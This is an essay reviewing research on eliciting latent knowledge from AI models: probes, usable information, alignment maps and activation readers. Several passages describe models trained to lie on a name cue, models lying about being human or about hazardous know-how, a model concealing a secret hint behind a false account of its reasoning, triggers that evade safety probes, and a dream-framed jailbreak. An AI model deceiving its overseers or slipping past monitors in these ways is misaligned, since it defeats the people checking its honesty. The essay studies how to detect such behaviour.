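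Suppose the diamond and a movable safe are each equally likely to be in the left or right half of a building, independently of each other. The diamond is protected if they are in the same half. The predictor stores both positions, so its state contains one bit of information about whether the diamond is protected. But a linear reader, which can only multiply each stored value by a weight and add the results, gets no usable information, because neither position on its own makes protection more likely. If the predictor also computes whether the two are in the same half and stores the result, the linear reader gets the whole bit.

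Computation has thus created usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it cannot create mutual information. Xu and colleagues make the same point with RSA encryption. For someone with unlimited computing power, a message and its encrypted form carry the same mutual information about any topic, but a language program can use only the decrypted text.

An imperfect reader can also demonstrate usable information. If the chance of theft is 50%, a reader that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits, so the usable information is at least 0.71 bits. Under Demski's definition, the same reader would not show that the predictor knows anything.

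Usable information is also much easier to measure than an L-score, because establishing an L-score requires ruling out every program that would give a lower one. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated from examples, with an error that depends on how complex the family of predictors is. For typical families, halving the error takes about four times as many examples.

What the predictor counts as knowing still depends mostly on the choice of *V*. A linear family limits the reporter almost entirely to explicit representations, while a family of very large networks brings back the problem of unlimited calculation. Within the family, a long program is penalized no more than a short one.

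Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set a limit on running time and then charge for length. Among the programs that run within the limit, they choose the one that minimises

program length + expected loss in bits over the whole dataset.

The length of this program is the "epiplexity" of the data, meaning the amount of structure that an observer with that much computing time can extract. The remaining loss measures the part that looks random to the observer. In a version for labelled data, the program takes one quantity as input, such as the predictor's state, and predicts another, such as whether the diamond is safe.

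With a suitable time limit, this measure excludes trial division and counts only the translator's million bits against it. Memorising a single situation also becomes pointless, because it would add 800,000 bits to the program and save at most one bit per question about that situation. But the result depends on the number of questions. If the translator saves 0.71 bits per answer, it takes about 1.4 million answers to offset its length. For a smaller dataset, the best program under this measure might just guess.

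Finzi and colleagues also explain why Levin complexity is a poor guide to what an observer can predict. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. The sequence has low Levin complexity because a short, fast program containing the seed can print it. Yet they prove that an observer who lacks the seed and is limited to a practical amount of computation finds almost every bit unpredictable. Their proof averages over random seeds. If every message in a dataset were instead encrypted with the same seed, the best program could contain that seed, even if nobody could discover it. They suggest in passing that one could count only models that a given training procedure can reach.

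### The cost of drawing an answer out

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure what a particular training procedure has to add to a model. They want to distinguish further training that draws out an ability the model already had from training that teaches a new one. The model may perform equally badly on the task before either kind of training.

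In their method, the model predicts each training label before it learns from it. The cost of a label is the number of bits needed to encode it given the model's prediction, so a surprising label costs more. The excess description length is

(total cost of the *n* labels during training) − *n* × (average cost of a new label after training).

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and each takes 1 bit to encode until the model finds the pattern and 0.1 bits afterwards. At 0.1 bits each, all the labels would take 100 bits, and the excess is whatever the total adds to that. If the model finds the pattern after 50 labels, the total is 50 + 95 = 145 bits and the excess is 45. If it needs 800 labels, the total is 820 bits and the excess is 720. An excess of only 45 bits suggests that the model needed little help to use what it already contained.

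This comes close to Demski's idea that a slightly different version of the knower could report the fact, and it accounts for how hard that version is to find. But the final loss has to be low as well as the excess. Donoway and colleagues show that random labels also give an excess near zero, because the model learns nothing from them that helps with new cases. Even when both are low, the measure doesn't identify an honest reporter, because training on easy questions could elicit a human simulator with an equally low excess if the predictor already models people.

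### Measurements on language models

Researchers have begun to measure usable information in the activations of language models, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measures it in several models, including some from the Llama series, by estimating how easily a family of readers can predict the correct answer from each layer.

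The amount of usable information can fall from one layer to the next as well as rise. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues trained a linear reader to tell true statements from false ones. In small models such as Llama-3-8B, the reader worked best on the middle layers. Earlier layers had evidently put the information into a form that a linear reader could use, and later layers either lost it or stored it in a less accessible form. The reporter's score therefore depends on where in the predictor it reads. Demski's programs avoid this problem because they receive the whole execution trace.

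*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a conditional version of the measure, which counts the information a reader can use from one source beyond what another source provides. This fits latent knowledge closely, because if the sources are the predictor's state and the video, the measure gives how much a limited reader learns from the state that it couldn't learn from the video. After an undetectable theft, anything the reader can tell about the diamond's location would count as this additional information. But measuring it would require correct labels for undetectable thefts, which developers don't have.

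High usable information also doesn't show that the model uses the fact. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a trained reader measures whether information is available in a model's activations, not whether it affects what the model does. *Representation in large language models* (2025) likewise counts information as a representation only if the model itself can exploit it. Christiano's criterion is also stricter than availability, because it requires the predictor to use the fact. A reporter limited only by computing cost could therefore reveal facts that the predictor represents but doesn't use, such as what is happening behind an intact screen.

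## How much do small probes recover from real models?

The closest thing researchers have built to a restricted reporter is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. The model stays fixed during this training, so the probe's output must come from the activations or from the probe's own calculations. A linear probe can only weight the activations, add them up and compare the total with a threshold. A larger probe passes them through a small neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP). *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of falsehood detection in language models, describes both kinds. For a layer with 4,096 activations, its linear probe would have 4,097 parameters, and its MLP probe, with 256 hidden units (intermediate values), would have about 1.05 million.

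If linear probes recover as much as larger ones, an honest reporter for the same facts can be very simple. But this would be weak evidence about the predictors that worry ARC. Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts are mostly human ones and a probe has little to translate. Experimenters also know most of the correct labels, including those for the hard test cases, whereas nobody can label an undetectable theft. And each probe answers one fixed question, so it doesn't have to interpret other questions.

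### An older debate about probe size

Computational linguists argued about probe size before ARC described ELK. They trained probes to recover grammar from language models, for example by labelling each word's part of speech. When a probe succeeded, they couldn't tell whether the model represented grammar or the probe had learned it from its own training examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate these explanations with a **control task**. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 used for parts of speech, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. They trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, the language model would not represent them, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. A probe's **selectivity** is its accuracy on the real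 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The experiment used about 40,000 training sentences and the first layer of ELMo, an early language model that represents each word with 1,024 numbers. The weight counts below follow from these dimensions. The "rank 10" linear probe reduces the activations to ten numbers, as the smaller MLP does, but without the MLP's nonlinear step.

| Probe | Weights needed | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity |
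|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46,000 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 10,700 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 10,700 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 1.07 million | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The largest MLP beats the ordinary linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on parts of speech and by 21.6 points on the random labels, so nearly all its extra capacity went into memorising. The two smallest probes have the same number of weights, but the linear one is about twice as selective, so the number of weights isn't the only thing that matters.

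The results were less clear for a harder task, finding which other word each word depends on grammatically. A simple probe that compares pairs of words got 89.0% right, with a selectivity of 6.6 points. An MLP with two hidden layers got 93.9% right, but its selectivity was only 1.9 points. The MLP may have recovered grammatical information that the simple probe missed, or it may itself have learned part of the task.

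Hewitt and Liang found several ways to raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy, including using fewer hidden units and applying weight decay, a standard complexity penalty whose strength they had to tune. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for small probes. They treated probing as a way to measure the mutual information between a model's activations and a property. Subtracting any probe's average loss from the initial uncertainty about the property gives a lower limit on this mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter limit, so they recommended using the best probe researchers can train, whatever its size. They also objected that selectivity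 counts memorising against a probe, although knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising.

As they pointed out themselves, this argument implies that a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language but nothing about BERT, the language model they studied. BERT almost certainly produces different activations for any two sentences, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the sentence from its activations. By the data-processing inequality, the activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They concluded that researchers needed a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract. Usable information is one attempt to provide that definition.

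Their experiments also show that large probes can miss information that is almost certainly present. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs of various sizes and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which represents a word by the same numbers in every sentence. BERT's activations reflect both the word and its context, so in theory they are at least as informative as fastText's representations. Yet BERT gave a higher estimate for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. In English, the remaining uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, but in Basque it was 0.36 with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. The probes had too few examples to learn to extract everything that BERT's activations contained, and a reporter with plenty of capacity could fail in the same way.

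The two sides were closer than they seemed. Pimentel and colleagues had proposed a control that compares a model's activations with a version that keeps only the word's identity. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed that this control and Hewitt and Liang's have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms, and that in practice they lead to largely the same choice of probes.

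In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) suggested reporting a probe's accuracy and complexity together. They train many probes and keep each one that no other probe beats on both simplicity and accuracy. These probes form the **Pareto frontier**, a curve showing how much accuracy rises with complexity. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe can memorise training data with shuffled labels. Simplicity alone would be a poor guide, because the simplest linear probes do better with a representation that only identifies the word than with BERT. In English, looking up how the training data labelled each word gives 86% accuracy on parts of speech.

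For each language, representation and task, they trained 50 networks with between zero and five hidden layers. Small probes did about as well as large ones on parts of speech and single grammatical links, but more complex probes were more accurate at recovering a sentence's whole tree of grammatical relations. On that task, the area under the frontier in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText, while in Marathi fastText was slightly ahead, 0.27 to 0.25. Limiting a reader's complexity seems to reduce accuracy only a little when one stored value nearly determines the answer, and more when the answer depends on the relations among many parts, as in Hudson's harder questions about the vault.

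Researchers still use control tasks on current models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation really encodes a property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls to test probes that predict whether copying a particular hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model reach the answer directly. Earlier states help more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position.

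The study measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes beat the position control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so their scores reflect more than position.

However, high selectivity wouldn't show that a reporter is honest, because control tasks detect memorising, and a reporter that reads off what a guard will believe needn't memorise anything.

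### Models that answer wrongly on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) came closer to ARC's problem by creating models that give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. They fine-tuned eight base models from the Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral families on twelve datasets, which included arithmetic and factual questions. The training data gave correct answers when the prompt contained the name Alice and systematically wrong ones when it contained Bob, and the "quirky" models learned to do the same.

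The experimenters then trained linear probes on Alice's easy questions, using the correct answers as labels, and tested them on Bob's hard questions. In arithmetic, for example, questions with longer numbers are harder. The truth and the answer the model is about to give usually coincide on Alice's questions but differ on Bob's. Alice's questions therefore correspond to the SmartVault's open thefts, and Bob's to the undetectable ones.

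The probes usually tracked the truth, especially in the models' middle layers. The best method used logistic regression to fit a linear probe on "contrast pairs", the activations for a question with each of its two possible answers attached. Mallen and colleagues report how much of a gap each method recovers, where the gap is the difference in AUROC between the model's own answers for Alice and for Bob. The best method recovered 89% of the gap when the probes were trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than the training questions. If a model scored 0.9 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, a probe that recovered 75% of the gap would score 0.75 on Bob's questions.

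Probes on the middle layers probably succeed because the model has worked out the correct answer by then but hasn't yet replaced it with Bob's. Closer to the output, the activations depend more on the name in the prompt. Choosing an earlier layer therefore partly has the same effect as a penalty on values computed late. Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector of unusual internal activity, which flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector might be enough for narrow elicitation.

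These results are good evidence that a very small reporter can sometimes distinguish the truth from the model's output, even on questions harder than any in its training data. But all the probes were linear, so we don't know whether larger ones would have recovered more of the gap or less. The task may also be easier than ELK, because the base models had probably learned to answer many of the questions before they were taught Bob's errors. The extra training may have added a small correction at the end without changing the original representation.

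### Larger probes on unfamiliar data

Bob's questions differ from Alice's mainly in the name and the difficulty. Probes often do far worse when the test data differ in other ways. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained multilayer networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that these probes failed on simple negations of statements like those in their training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that such failures led other researchers to suspect that the probes had found features that merely correlate with truth in the training data.

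A linear probe might rely on such a feature because it can't represent a better one, in which case a larger probe should help. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared a linear probe with a network that has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. For Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe has about 4,100 parameters and the network has about 1.09 million. The labels recorded whether each statement was true. On simple statements in their original wording, both probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with this model.

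The experimenters then altered the statements by adding typing errors, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them into the word order of Yoda, a character in *Star Wars*. The less predictable a set of statements was to the language model, the worse the probes did. A line fitted to the results had a slope of −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the larger one, so the extra parameters did not slow the decline.

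Haller and colleagues retrained the probes on the altered statements, so the probes didn't have to generalise from ordinary sentences to strange ones. The decline therefore suggests that the models' own representations of truth become less distinct. The decline also appeared among questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in an ordinary benchmark test, so ignorance of the subject doesn't explain it. But both probes read only the final token of each statement (its last word or part of a word), and the missing information could have been elsewhere in the model.

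Probes with extra capacity did slightly better in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). The probes were trained to recognise true medical answers written in textbook style, then tested on other styles. Adding one hidden layer to a linear probe raised the AUROC by an average of 0.037 across 16 combinations of language model and style. The gain was within the margin of error in 15 of them, and the study concludes that the larger probe found no meaningful additional signal. That may be slightly too strong, since individually uncertain gains can still reflect a real average improvement.

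A difference-of-means probe is simpler than the ordinary linear probe: its weights are the average activations for true answers minus the average for false ones. In the study, it beat the ordinary probe by an average of 0.070 on the style furthest from the textbooks, perhaps because the ordinary probe had fitted the textbook style too closely.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on labelled examples of honest and deceptive responses, then tested them on data that differed in kind as well as in wording: four other kinds of lie told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a model with 24 billion parameters. Their linear probe has one weight for each activation. Their quadratic probe also uses products of pairs of activations, with a restriction that limits the number of weights. The table gives each probe's AUROC at two layers, one a fifth of the way through the model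 and the other about two-thirds of the way through.

| Kind of lie | Linear, early | Quadratic, early | Linear, later | Quadratic, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making false claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

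The linear probe averages 0.47 and the quadratic probe 0.42, so both do slightly worse than guessing. The quadratic probe is ahead in three of the eight comparisons, but scores below 0.5 in all three. A score of 0.13 means the probe ranks an honest response as more deceptive than a lie 87% of the time. In that case, the activations do distinguish lies from honest responses, but in the opposite direction from the training data. A probe restricted to two directions in the activations, one for truth and one for whether a statement is affirmative or negative, averages 0.48, about the same as the full linear probe.

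Changing the labels made far more difference than changing the probe's size. Moustafa and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations after a follow-up question about whether the model's last response was deceptive. Probes trained on the general examples averaged 0.41, while those trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half averaged 0.93. The second figure is optimistic, because a probe trained within one dataset can also learn that dataset's peculiarities, but it shows that a linear probe was large enough to separate these lies from honest responses.

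Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, likewise found that training data matter a lot, using only linear probes. They trained the probes on pairs of instructions, one telling a model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. A single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind after seeing the results would have raised it by 0.108. Developers facing ELK can't pick probes this way for deception that nobody has detected.

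None of these experiments shows a larger probe recovering much knowledge that a linear probe missed. Added capacity mostly helped probes memorise labels in the part-of-speech experiments. Its average effect on unfamiliar data in the truth and deception experiments ranged from a gain of 0.037 to a loss of 0.05. These experiments also tested only modest increases in size. The largest probe has about a million parameters, far fewer than the language models some researchers now use to read activations.

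The results conflict on other points. The difference-of-means probe did best on the most unfamiliar medical text, but on the four kinds of lie it averaged only 0.41, below the ordinary linear probe. Haller and colleagues trace the failures to the model's representations, while Moustafa and colleagues' results suggest the probe's training data is responsible. Both explanations may be right, because rewording a statement differs from introducing a new kind of lie. Alice's easy questions may have been enough to train a probe for Bob's hard ones because neither the wording nor the property being probed changed.

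Larger probes could still be useful for facts that a model represents only in separate parts, as the results on whole grammatical trees suggest. A statement's truth may not be such a fact in current models, since linear probes already recover it almost perfectly when the wording is ordinary. But a probe large enough to compute an answer may still fail to learn how. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves this for models whose hidden behaviour depends on a trigger close to a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no practical program can tell from random numbers without the key. An MLP could represent the function and memorise its training examples perfectly, but it would do no better than guessing on new inputs. The proof concerns the worst case, and with simpler triggers a nonlinear probe may succeed where a linear one fails.

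## What goes wrong when a reporter may compute anything?

A reporter with unlimited computation could answer all of Hudson's questions, including those that need a long calculation. Demski's level 3 requires such a reporter, because the reporter must infer everything it can from the predictor's activity. He imagines a probability distribution over facts about the world, which the reporter updates on the predictor's full execution trace. Anything the updated distribution makes likely counts as part of the trace's meaning, however much simulation it takes to find.

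Demski considered unlimited computation intractable but harmless, since the reporter would still reveal everything the predictor knows. He assumed that all the reporter's inferences are sound. But developers who remove the limit will get whichever reporter training finds, and they can check it only on questions they can answer themselves. A large reporter can answer those questions correctly without learning much from the predictor. It may construct the structure people are looking for out of activations that don't contain it, or answer from its own knowledge of the world. In both cases, those correct answers give no reason to trust the reporter when only the predictor knows the answer.

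### Invented structure

Suppose a predictor's state is a code number, different for each of 1,000 situations, and the predictor computes nothing about diamonds. A reporter with a table of 1,000 entries can turn each code number into the diamond's location. A different table would turn the same numbers into the guard's location, or into false locations for the diamond. Everything about diamonds is in the table, since the predictor contributes only the code number. The same thing could happen on a larger scale in ARC's worst cases, where identifying human concepts takes more complexity than specifying the predictor.

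*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that one test for invented structure, changing the predictor's activations, fails if the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complex. The test assumes that if the predictor uses a variable for the diamond's location, changing that variable will change the forecast in a predictable way, whereas a table that exists only in the reporter will have no such effect.

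They study causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what a neural network does. One of their examples is a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the network should complete with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one inner variable, which records whether the person giving is the first or the second one named. If it is the second, the algorithm outputs the first name, and vice versa. The test for whether a network implements this algorithm has four steps:

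1. An **alignment map** converts the activations in one layer into an equal number of new variables. The map must be reversible. Some of the new variables stand for the algorithm's inner variable.
2. The experimenter replaces those variables with their values from another sentence, in which the first person named does the giving.
3. The reversed map converts the result back into activations, and the network finishes its computation.
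4. The experimenter makes the same replacement in the algorithm, which now outputs "Kristi", and checks whether the network does too.

The **interchange intervention accuracy** is the share of such replacements for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A high score is supposed to mean that the network contains the variable and uses it. The alignment map serves much the same purpose as the function *T* in the direct translator that Christiano and colleagues describe.

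The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- Every layer preserves all the information in the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map with a perfect score. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable for real networks, though the second and third don't always hold.

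The second and third assumptions suggest how a map can do this. Since the activations still determine the input, the map can recover the sentence the network received and run the algorithm itself. After the replacement, it can choose activations that make the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer. The map then does all of the algorithm's computation, and the network only converts the chosen activations into a name. If every algorithm matches the network perfectly, a perfect match gives no information about which one the network uses.

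A theorem that a map exists doesn't guarantee that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of different complexity and applied them to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models had learned to complete the sentences about names, but the most complex maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and scored 100% even on models whose parameters were still random. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps' scores rose roughly in step with the model's performance, and approached 100% only once it was fully trained.

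Sutter and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small network that compares two pairs of vectors and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. With a linear map, the score for the natural algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, as if the relevant variables were no longer there, but with a nonlinear map it didn't fall. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on random networks, but no map scored much above 50% for an algorithm that just copies the first vector. They think their maps were too small for that algorithm. In practice, then, even large maps don't always find a match.

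These results make Christiano's criterion for knowledge harder to apply, because changing the activations is the obvious way to test whether the predictor uses a fact. With an unrestricted map, even a random network would pass this test.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem, but a linear map misses anything the network stores in a nonlinear form. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks and recommend deciding case by case. In one of their experiments, the complex map scored poorly on sentences with names absent from its training data, so it had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable. Testing on unfamiliar cases can therefore expose a map that adds structure the network lacks, but only if the experimenter knows what the output should be.

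### Answers from the reader's own knowledge

The largest readers that researchers have built are language models trained to describe another model's activations. The experimenter runs the target model on some text, inserts its activations into the reader in place of ordinary words, and asks the reader a question in plain language. Unlike a probe, such a reader can answer many different questions. A reader with eight billion parameters is also about 8,000 times the size of the largest probes in the experiments on truth and deception.

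A reader of this size already encodes many facts. If the target processes the words "United States" and the reader correctly names the dollar as the currency, the reader may have found this fact in the target's activations, or it may have recovered those words and supplied the currency from its own training. Researchers call recovering the target's input **text inversion**.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this with six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Their trained reader uses Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model with no extra training. The control gives the same type of model the original text and no activations.

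| Target and reader | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only | LIT minus text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% | 0 points |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% | −7 points |

Access to the activations brought no overall benefit. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary Llama model that saw only the reconstructed text also averaged about 64%, so reconstructing the text could account for the reader's whole score.

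A correct answer about a well-known fact could come from either the target or the reader, because both models have learned such facts. Li and colleagues therefore taught target models facts about fictional people, including their country of origin and favourite food. In one version, the facts fitted the stereotypes that the names suggest. In another, the experimenters shuffled the facts among the people. In a third, they made up the names and facts entirely. The reader received the target's activations on a text that gave a person's name, and had to report what the target had learned about that person. The table shows how often the answers about country of origin were correct.

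| Facts taught to the target | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Match the name's stereotype | 72% | 36% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Entirely made up | 0% | 0% |

The activations double the score in the first row, but the reader was guessing a country from the name, not retrieving the target's knowledge. If it had been retrieving that knowledge, it should have done equally well after the shuffle. Instead, its answers agreed better with the original facts than with the shuffled ones the target had learned. It probably beat the text-only model partly because LIT trains it to answer briefly, and the scoring ignored anything after the first 20 tokens.

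In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained a reader on the made-up facts and applied it to a target model that had never seen them. A faithful reader would have had nothing to report, but this one gave the "correct" answer for between 12% and 45% of people, depending on the question. It was right about favourite foods 45% of the time with this target, and only 25% of the time with a target that had learned the facts. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses explain some of this. Even so, the scores are very weak evidence of what either target had learned.

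In the SmartVault example, a reader like this might learn that vaults with broken alarms usually get robbed. It would then report many thefts correctly without consulting the predictor's model of the room. If a theft left no sign that the reader recognised, it would report that the diamond was safe, even if the predictor represented the theft.

### Secrets that the text doesn't contain

Other experiments give better evidence that large readers can find information in activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on about a million examples, including questions about a target's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words just before or after a set of activations. They then tested the readers on copies of the target that had since learned a secret. In the game Taboo, for example, each of twenty models gives hints about a secret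 word without using it. The prompts don't contain the secret, and the readers had not been trained on activations from these copies, so neither text inversion nor the reader's general knowledge should reveal a particular model's word.

The reader named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of interpreting activations. On another task, where a model follows a hidden instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Methods that don't use activations were also competitive. The best of these, which got the model to complete a sentence beginning "The secret is", beat the reader on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

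Karvonen and colleagues also used shuffled facts about fictional people. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to about 14% for a fully trained one, and a reader for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The untrained reader also received the activations, so these figures don't include a text-only control. But the reader had not been trained on facts about these people, so the improvement probably reflects some reading of the activations. The targets answered over 80% of similar questions correctly when asked directly, so the reader recovered only a small part of their knowledge. It also often guessed wrongly, because its training hadn't taught it to express uncertainty.

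*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* makes the test for text inversion more direct.

In this 2026 paper, three versions of one model, each with its own secret word, processed the same text. The reader, trained only on the original model, gave three different answers. Since the text was identical, the differences must have come from the activations.

### Narrow channels and better baselines

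Researchers have also tried limiting what passes from the target to the reader. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) splits the reader into two parts. An encoder turns the activations for each token into 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768, and a decoder, which is a full language model, answers questions using only these concepts. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't compute an answer and pass it on.

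The channel is very narrow. Choosing 16 concepts from the list conveys about 196 bits, and recording the strength of each with 16 bits would add another 256. The 4,096 activations would take 65,536 bits at the same precision. But the channel doesn't limit the information already in the decoder, so the decoder can still guess.

Huang and colleagues compared this reader with the target's own account of its behaviour in three situations:

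- **Disguised requests.** Prompts tricked Llama 3.1 8B into giving dangerous instructions, for example by presenting them as part of a dream. The reader recognised the harmful action in 50% of the dream cases. All the other methods stayed below 30%, including giving Llama the transcript and asking what had happened.
- **Secret hints.** The target received the answer to a hard question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked, it usually claimed to have used a clever calculation, while the readers more often revealed the hint.
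- **Inserted concepts.** The experimenters added a concept, such as oceans, directly to the target's activations while it processed the message "Hi." The reader named the concept much more often than the target did.

The inserted concepts are the best test of reading, because the text contains no clue to them. In the hint experiment, the user's message contained the hint, so a reader could report it by text inversion. A more capable model might do better than Llama did at identifying the disguised requests from the text.

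A narrow channel also lets people inspect the evidence for an answer. When Llama wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90%. Earlier research found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this error, which supports the decoder's answer. The evidence was weaker when the decoder attributed Llama's refusals of harmful requests to legal liability. A matching concept was active in 48 of 50 cases, but its description also covered full stops and references to future events, so it might be active in many unrelated texts.

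*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses a similar division. One model turns an activation into text without seeing the question, and another answers the question from that text alone. People can read everything the second model receives, although that model may still add knowledge of its own.

The choice of text-only baseline can decide whether a reader seems useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, study a pair of models, one that describes an activation in words and one that reconstructs the activation from the description. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and a writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it saw descriptions of its own activations than when it saw the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more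 accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with either. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen couldn't report but that a stronger model could infer from the text.

As the describing model trained for longer, its descriptions kept getting more useful for reconstructing activations, but they became more informative about a book's period at first and then less so. Bazzani and Mossing point out that repeating the original text word for word could also satisfy the training objective. They cite other research in which several methods of reading activations were no better than a transcript at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

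Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter control in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They trained a model on the same tasks as the reader but gave it all the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the reader. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held for every task, readers could still show what a particular activation contains, but they would be no better than text for monitoring a model.

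The same researchers found one case where activations seemed to help. They asked why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and scored the answers out of 5. With only the last activation, the reader scored 1.26, less than Qwen itself did from the full text. It matched Qwen with about 20 activations and beat it with 50, scoring 2.10. On narrower tasks, however, Bauer and colleagues could consistently train their readers to match linear probes but never to do significantly better. Similarly, in the experiments on small probes, extra capacity recovered little that a linear probe had missed.

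### Controls when nobody knows the answer

The most convincing experiments use facts that the experimenters planted in the target and kept out of both the text and the reader's training. A correct answer must then come from the activations, unless the reader guessed it. But the experimenters have to know a fact to plant it, and they express it in human concepts from the start, so success with a secret word doesn't show that a reader can translate a predictor's unfamiliar way of representing a theft.

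Without correct answers, developers can't measure whether the reader is more accurate than an equally capable text-only model. They can only see where the two disagree. If the reader reports a theft and the text-only model doesn't, the reader may have found something in the predictor's state or may be wrong. An owner who can choose from many plans could reject every plan that causes a disagreement, but that wouldn't rule out plans on which both models make the same mistake.

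Some controls don't require correct answers. Developers could give the reporter the state of an untrained predictor that has received the same video and actions. If the reporter's answers stayed the same, it would be computing them from the inputs instead of using the trained predictor's inferences. Developers could also keep the text or video fixed and vary the activations, as Bauer and colleagues do by using identical tokens preceded by different contexts. A reader that relies only on those tokens would give the same answer each time.

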